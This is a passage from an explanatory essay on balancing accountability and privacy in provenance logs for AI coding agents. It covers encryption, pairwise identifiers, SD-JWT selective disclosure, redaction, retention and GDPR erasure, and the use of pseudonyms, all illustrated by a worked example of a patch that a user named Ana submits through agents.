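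Another option is to encrypt the text so that only a named auditor can read it. Anyone can store the encrypted copy safely, and the company under investigation can't withhold it if the auditor or a neutral party has one too. But somebody has to choose the auditor before a dispute arises, and everyone has to trust that the auditor won't read records out of curiosity. Anyone who steals the auditor's key can read all the records. Requiring two keys, held by different organisations, would reduce both risks, though losing either key would make the records unreadable.

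Even perfect encryption will eventually fail if people keep the data forever, according to the EDPB, which lists quantum computers among the risks to plan for. Encrypted text therefore belongs in erasable storage, with only a salted hash in the permanent log.

### Breaking the links

Services can still compare identifiers when the text is hidden. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the trace identifier so that only an auditor can read it, when a service doesn't need to match records itself. They also suggest pairwise identifiers, which differ for each service. The airline would see "a-51", the pharmacy "k-20" and the recruiter "m-77", and only the agent's operator would have the list that connects them.

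An investigator then depends on the operator for that list, which is a problem if the operator is the suspect. The services also can't compare records for legitimate reasons, such as identifying an agent that defrauds one shop after another. Pairwise identifiers do little to prevent tracking across services if the agent gives all three the same email address or payment card.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), suggests one-time tokens. The user gets a new token for each interaction, so even a single service can't build up a profile. But the service also can't remember the user's preferences or detect a banned user who returns.

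An organisation can hide its internal chain in a similar way. When a request leaves the company, its software replaces the list of people and agents with one opaque identifier, such as "buyer-7f3", and keeps the key to it in the company's audit store. The supplier in the earlier example would learn that the company placed an order, but not that the finance director was behind it. If something goes wrong, however, outsiders can't trace the chain past the company until it cooperates. The company could also produce a false list that blames a junior employee. Registering a salted hash of the true list when the order goes out would prevent the company from changing the list later, although it could still refuse to produce it.

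A service sometimes needs a trustworthy fact about a person but not the person's whole file. Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens (SD-JWT) is an IETF standard for this. Suppose a foundation that supports the library gives Ana a credential with her legal name, her employer, and the fact that she may submit patches:

1. The foundation combines each fact with its own secret salt, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes.
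2. It gives Ana the signed list, along with the facts and the salts.
3. Ana's software sends the code host the signed list, but only one fact and its salt, namely that she may submit patches.
4. The code host hashes what it received and checks that the result is on the signed list.

The foundation has now confirmed to the code host that Ana may submit patches, and the host can't work out her name or employer from the other hashes. But the signed list is the same each time she uses it, so two services that compare lists can tell they have dealt with the same person. To avoid this, the foundation has to issue many copies with different salts, one for each use. Selective disclosure also lets Ana choose what to reveal, but it gives her no bargaining power. If the code host insists on her employer's name, she can only reveal it or go elsewhere.

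### Removing things, and keeping them for less time

Redaction removes a passage from a record and usually leaves a mark in its place, as C2PA allows for files. Software can easily find email addresses and phone numbers. "I have to finish before my medical leave" contains neither, so a pattern-matching filter would leave it in. The AEPD suggests adding small language models, which might recognise the sentence as health information. These models will sometimes miss such sentences or remove something that matters. If the filter deletes the entire sentence, an investigator can no longer see that Ana's agent was working to a deadline.

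It is better to keep sensitive text from spreading in the first place. The AEPD warns that a model that serves many jobs can accumulate personal information from all of them, especially if an outside company runs it. The agency recommends that shared components like this record each request's source and type, but not its content. Each job can then keep its own log under its own rules. In Ana's case, the company running model A would keep no copy of her prompt, while Fixer's log would keep one for a limited time.

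Choosing how long to keep a record is difficult because people often discover security flaws late. A project could set a separate period for each part of the record, deleting prompts after a year but keeping the list of which agent wrote which lines for as long as people use the code. An investigator in the third year could still find every patch by the same agent, but could not learn whether Ana's deadline had affected this patch.

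Users can do some of this themselves. In October the AEPD urged people not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review agents' memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This helps with the copy a user can see, but Ana cannot see the sub-agent's log.

### What the GDPR asks of a log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes a pseudonym if somebody can reasonably connect it to its owner. Four of its rules matter most for provenance records:

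| Rule | What it requires | Example from Ana's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Use only the personal data that the purpose needs | The code host needs her permission to submit, not her reason for hurrying |
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for a specific purpose and don't reuse it for an incompatible one | Her employer shouldn't use a log kept for tracing flaws to rank its programmers |
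| Storage limitation | Delete or anonymise data once it has served its purpose | Somebody has to delete her prompt eventually |
| Right to erasure | Delete a person's data at their request, in certain circumstances | She may ask Fixer's company to delete the prompt sooner |

The first two rules are hard to reconcile with audit logs, which people keep because they can't predict what an investigator will ask. The GDPR requires them to know in advance why they need each item. The ICO also warns organisations against defining purposes broadly enough to cover everything an agent might do, and against giving agents information just because it might be useful one day. "Accountability" would be too broad by that standard. "Tracing security flaws in released versions for three years" is much better, because someone can check whether each field in the record is necessary for that purpose.

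*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 4 December, reports that several technology companies had planned to reuse private messages obtained through agents and similar tools as model training data. The Commission told them that this would break the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. It also pointed out that people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know that it can read their messages. Logs raise the same problem, because if Ana lets Fixer search her inbox for details of the bug, Ben's emails may end up in Fixer's log without his knowledge.

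Erasure conflicts most directly with append-only logs, which are useful because nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. The EDPB's guidelines are about blockchains, and parts of them don't apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself. But the GDPR also applies to transparency logs, and the reasoning carries over well. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance, or allow data to be kept for the life of the log merely because entries can't be deleted. Designers therefore have to plan for erasure from the start.

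Detached payloads make this possible:

1. Fixer's company registers a salted hash of Ana's prompt.
2. It keeps the prompt and the salt in ordinary storage.
3. When the retention period ends, or Ana makes a valid request, it deletes both, along with any copies.
4. The log still contains the hash, so all later entries still check out, but nobody can match the hash to her words.

The rest of the entry must not identify her either. If it contains "ana@example.org", deleting the salt achieves little.

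The EDPB is not entirely consistent about whether this is good enough. It recommends keyed hashes, which work much like salted ones, as proof that data existed, but elsewhere advises against putting any hashed personal data on a blockchain because erasure is so difficult. It is more comfortable with a perfectly hiding commitment, which also fixes a value without revealing it. Once the holder deletes the data and the secret that opens the commitment, no amount of computing power can recover the data from it, so a commitment is the safer choice for a log that may last for decades.

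Either method lets a company destroy evidence and cite privacy as the reason. If Fixer's company deletes the prompt and the salt the day after someone reports the flaw, the hash in the log no longer proves anything useful. The GDPR doesn't require this deletion, since its right to erasure exempts data needed for a legal claim. A good policy would stop all deletion as soon as a dispute begins, and an encrypted copy held by an auditor would protect against a company that ignores the policy.

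Git histories pose the same problem. Ana's sign-off puts her name and email address into the commit, and removing them would change the hash of that commit and every later one. The EDPB allows identifiable data to remain public for a blockchain's whole life only if the purpose justifies it and an assessment has dealt with the risks. By analogy, a project can reasonably argue for keeping the name of the person who certified the code, but it could hardly justify keeping a mention of her medical leave in a commit message. Ana could limit the harm from a permanent sign-off by using an email address only for this project.

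Correcting a record is easier than deleting from it. If a record wrongly names Ana as the author of line 35, a later entry can cancel the earlier one. The EDPB accepts this in some cases, even though the error stays visible.

These rules may soon change. The campaign group noyb reports in *AI* (2026) that EU member states have approved a change to the GDPR that, in the group's view, creates "massive loopholes for AI".

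### The case for more detail, and the case for less

Investigators benefit most from detail. If the record didn't mention Ana's deadline, nobody would think to test whether it led to a careless repair. Detail also helps people who want compensation. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, argues that before anyone can be held accountable for harm by an AI, someone must identify which AI caused it. This is hard because AIs can copy, split and merge. Flanagan, who worries about privacy, still calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

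Fuller records can also protect privacy. If an assistant sends a user's home address to a delivery company, the user needs a record to find out who received it. The AEPD wants organisations to trace personal data through their agents so that people can exercise their rights over it. If the system logged nothing, Ana could not find out whether the sub-agent had been told about her medical leave.

Logs also make surveillance easy. The AEPD warns that logs from an agent's components can be combined into detailed profiles of how people, such as employees, behave. A manager could see that someone asks for help with simple tasks, works at midnight or has started to ask about notice periods. The agency also considers preventing misuse by staff a proper use of traceability, so a company can have a good reason to collect data that it could later abuse.

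People who expect to be watched may stop using agents, or use them badly. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability, and a contractor who is looking for new work without telling current clients. If every website learned whom an agent was acting for, the people with disabilities would have to identify themselves on sites where other visitors stay anonymous. The contractor might leave out the condition that mattered most and get a worse result. This harm is hard to measure because people who hold back leave no record.

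Personal context in a record is useful mainly during an investigation, but it exposes people for as long as others can read it. Suppose 10,000 people each give an agent one task, and one of those tasks leads to an investigation. If everyone in the company can read the log, it exposes all 10,000 people's prompts to help with one case. If the log stays sealed until there is a reason to open it, the investigator gets nearly the same evidence and the other 9,999 people keep most of their privacy. Sealing the log does little to weaken deterrence, because careless operators can still expect someone to open it after an accident. But a sealed log can still be stolen or abused, so it should leave out facts that no plausible investigation would need.

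### When a pseudonym is enough

The same approach works for names. A pseudonym is accountable if its owner can be reached through it, keeps using it, and has given a legal name to someone who will release it under agreed conditions. Whether that is enough depends on what the other person needs:

| Need | Is a pseudonym enough? |
|---|---|
| Report a fault or get an agent stopped | Yes, if somebody reads the messages |
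| Judge a contributor by past work | Yes, if the contributor keeps the same pseudonym |
| Keep out someone who behaved badly | Only if the site limits each person to one account |
| Sue for damages | Only if somebody holds the legal name and a court can order its release |
| Check for a conflict of interest | Usually not, because the reader needs to know who the person works for |

The account behind the Matplotlib post was pseudonymous and unaccountable. Ana could use a pseudonym and still be accountable if she signed off her patch as "quill-27", answered questions about it under that name, and let the code host keep her legal name confidential. That seems sufficient for a 60-line repair to a public library, but publishers such as the ACM want an identifiable human on the byline of a scholarly paper.

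Pseudonyms have weaknesses too. The longer Ana uses one, the more work it connects, so a single slip that reveals her name links all of that work to her. In a team of three, everyone will know who "reviewer-2" is. The code host's list of real names is also an attractive target for thieves, and a government might demand it for reasons unrelated to code. The host should therefore ask for legal names only where someone could be harmed badly enough to need to sue.

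### Who should see what in Ana's record

The parts of Ana's record can now go to the people who need them:

| Part of the record | Public | Project's reviewers | Investigator with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible human | Ana or "quill-27", with a contact address | The same | Her legal name |
| Authors of the lines | AI agents | Which agent and model wrote which lines | The same, plus the ten lines that were replaced |
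| What Ana checked | That she signed off | That she ran the tests but hasn't opened lines 41–60 | Her approval, with its time and exact wording |
| The task | "Fix the crash on empty files" | The same, plus any limits she set on the repair | Her prompt, at first without the reason for her deadline |
| Delegation chain and trace identifier | Nothing | That Fixer used a sub-agent | All of it |
| Proof against tampering | A commitment to the sealed part | The same | The text and the secret needed to check it |
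| Her medical leave | Nothing | Nothing | Only if the exact words matter |

Ben can review the patch without knowing why Ana was in a hurry. If the deadline affected the work, the useful warning for him is that she hasn't read the last 20 lines, which the record already includes. The public needs even less. In many open-source projects anyone can read the pull request, so the second column is separate only if the project keeps it behind a login. Otherwise Ana should put nothing there that she wouldn't publish.

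The third column needs rules about who counts as an investigator. An investigator might be a security team investigating a confirmed flaw, or a court. Whoever holds the sealed part should ask for the reason in writing, release only the fields that the reason covers, and log each access. They should also tell Ana, unless that would spoil the inquiry.

Even this investigator can usually start without knowing about Ana's medical leave. Knowing that Ana set a deadline is enough to check whether the agent rushed, so a redacted prompt could read "I must finish before [reason removed]". The exact words matter only if the investigator reruns the agent to test their effect, because a model might respond differently to a medical leave than to a holiday.

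The sub-agent needed to know at most when to finish. If Fixer had given it only a date, without the reason, there would be no second log to redact.
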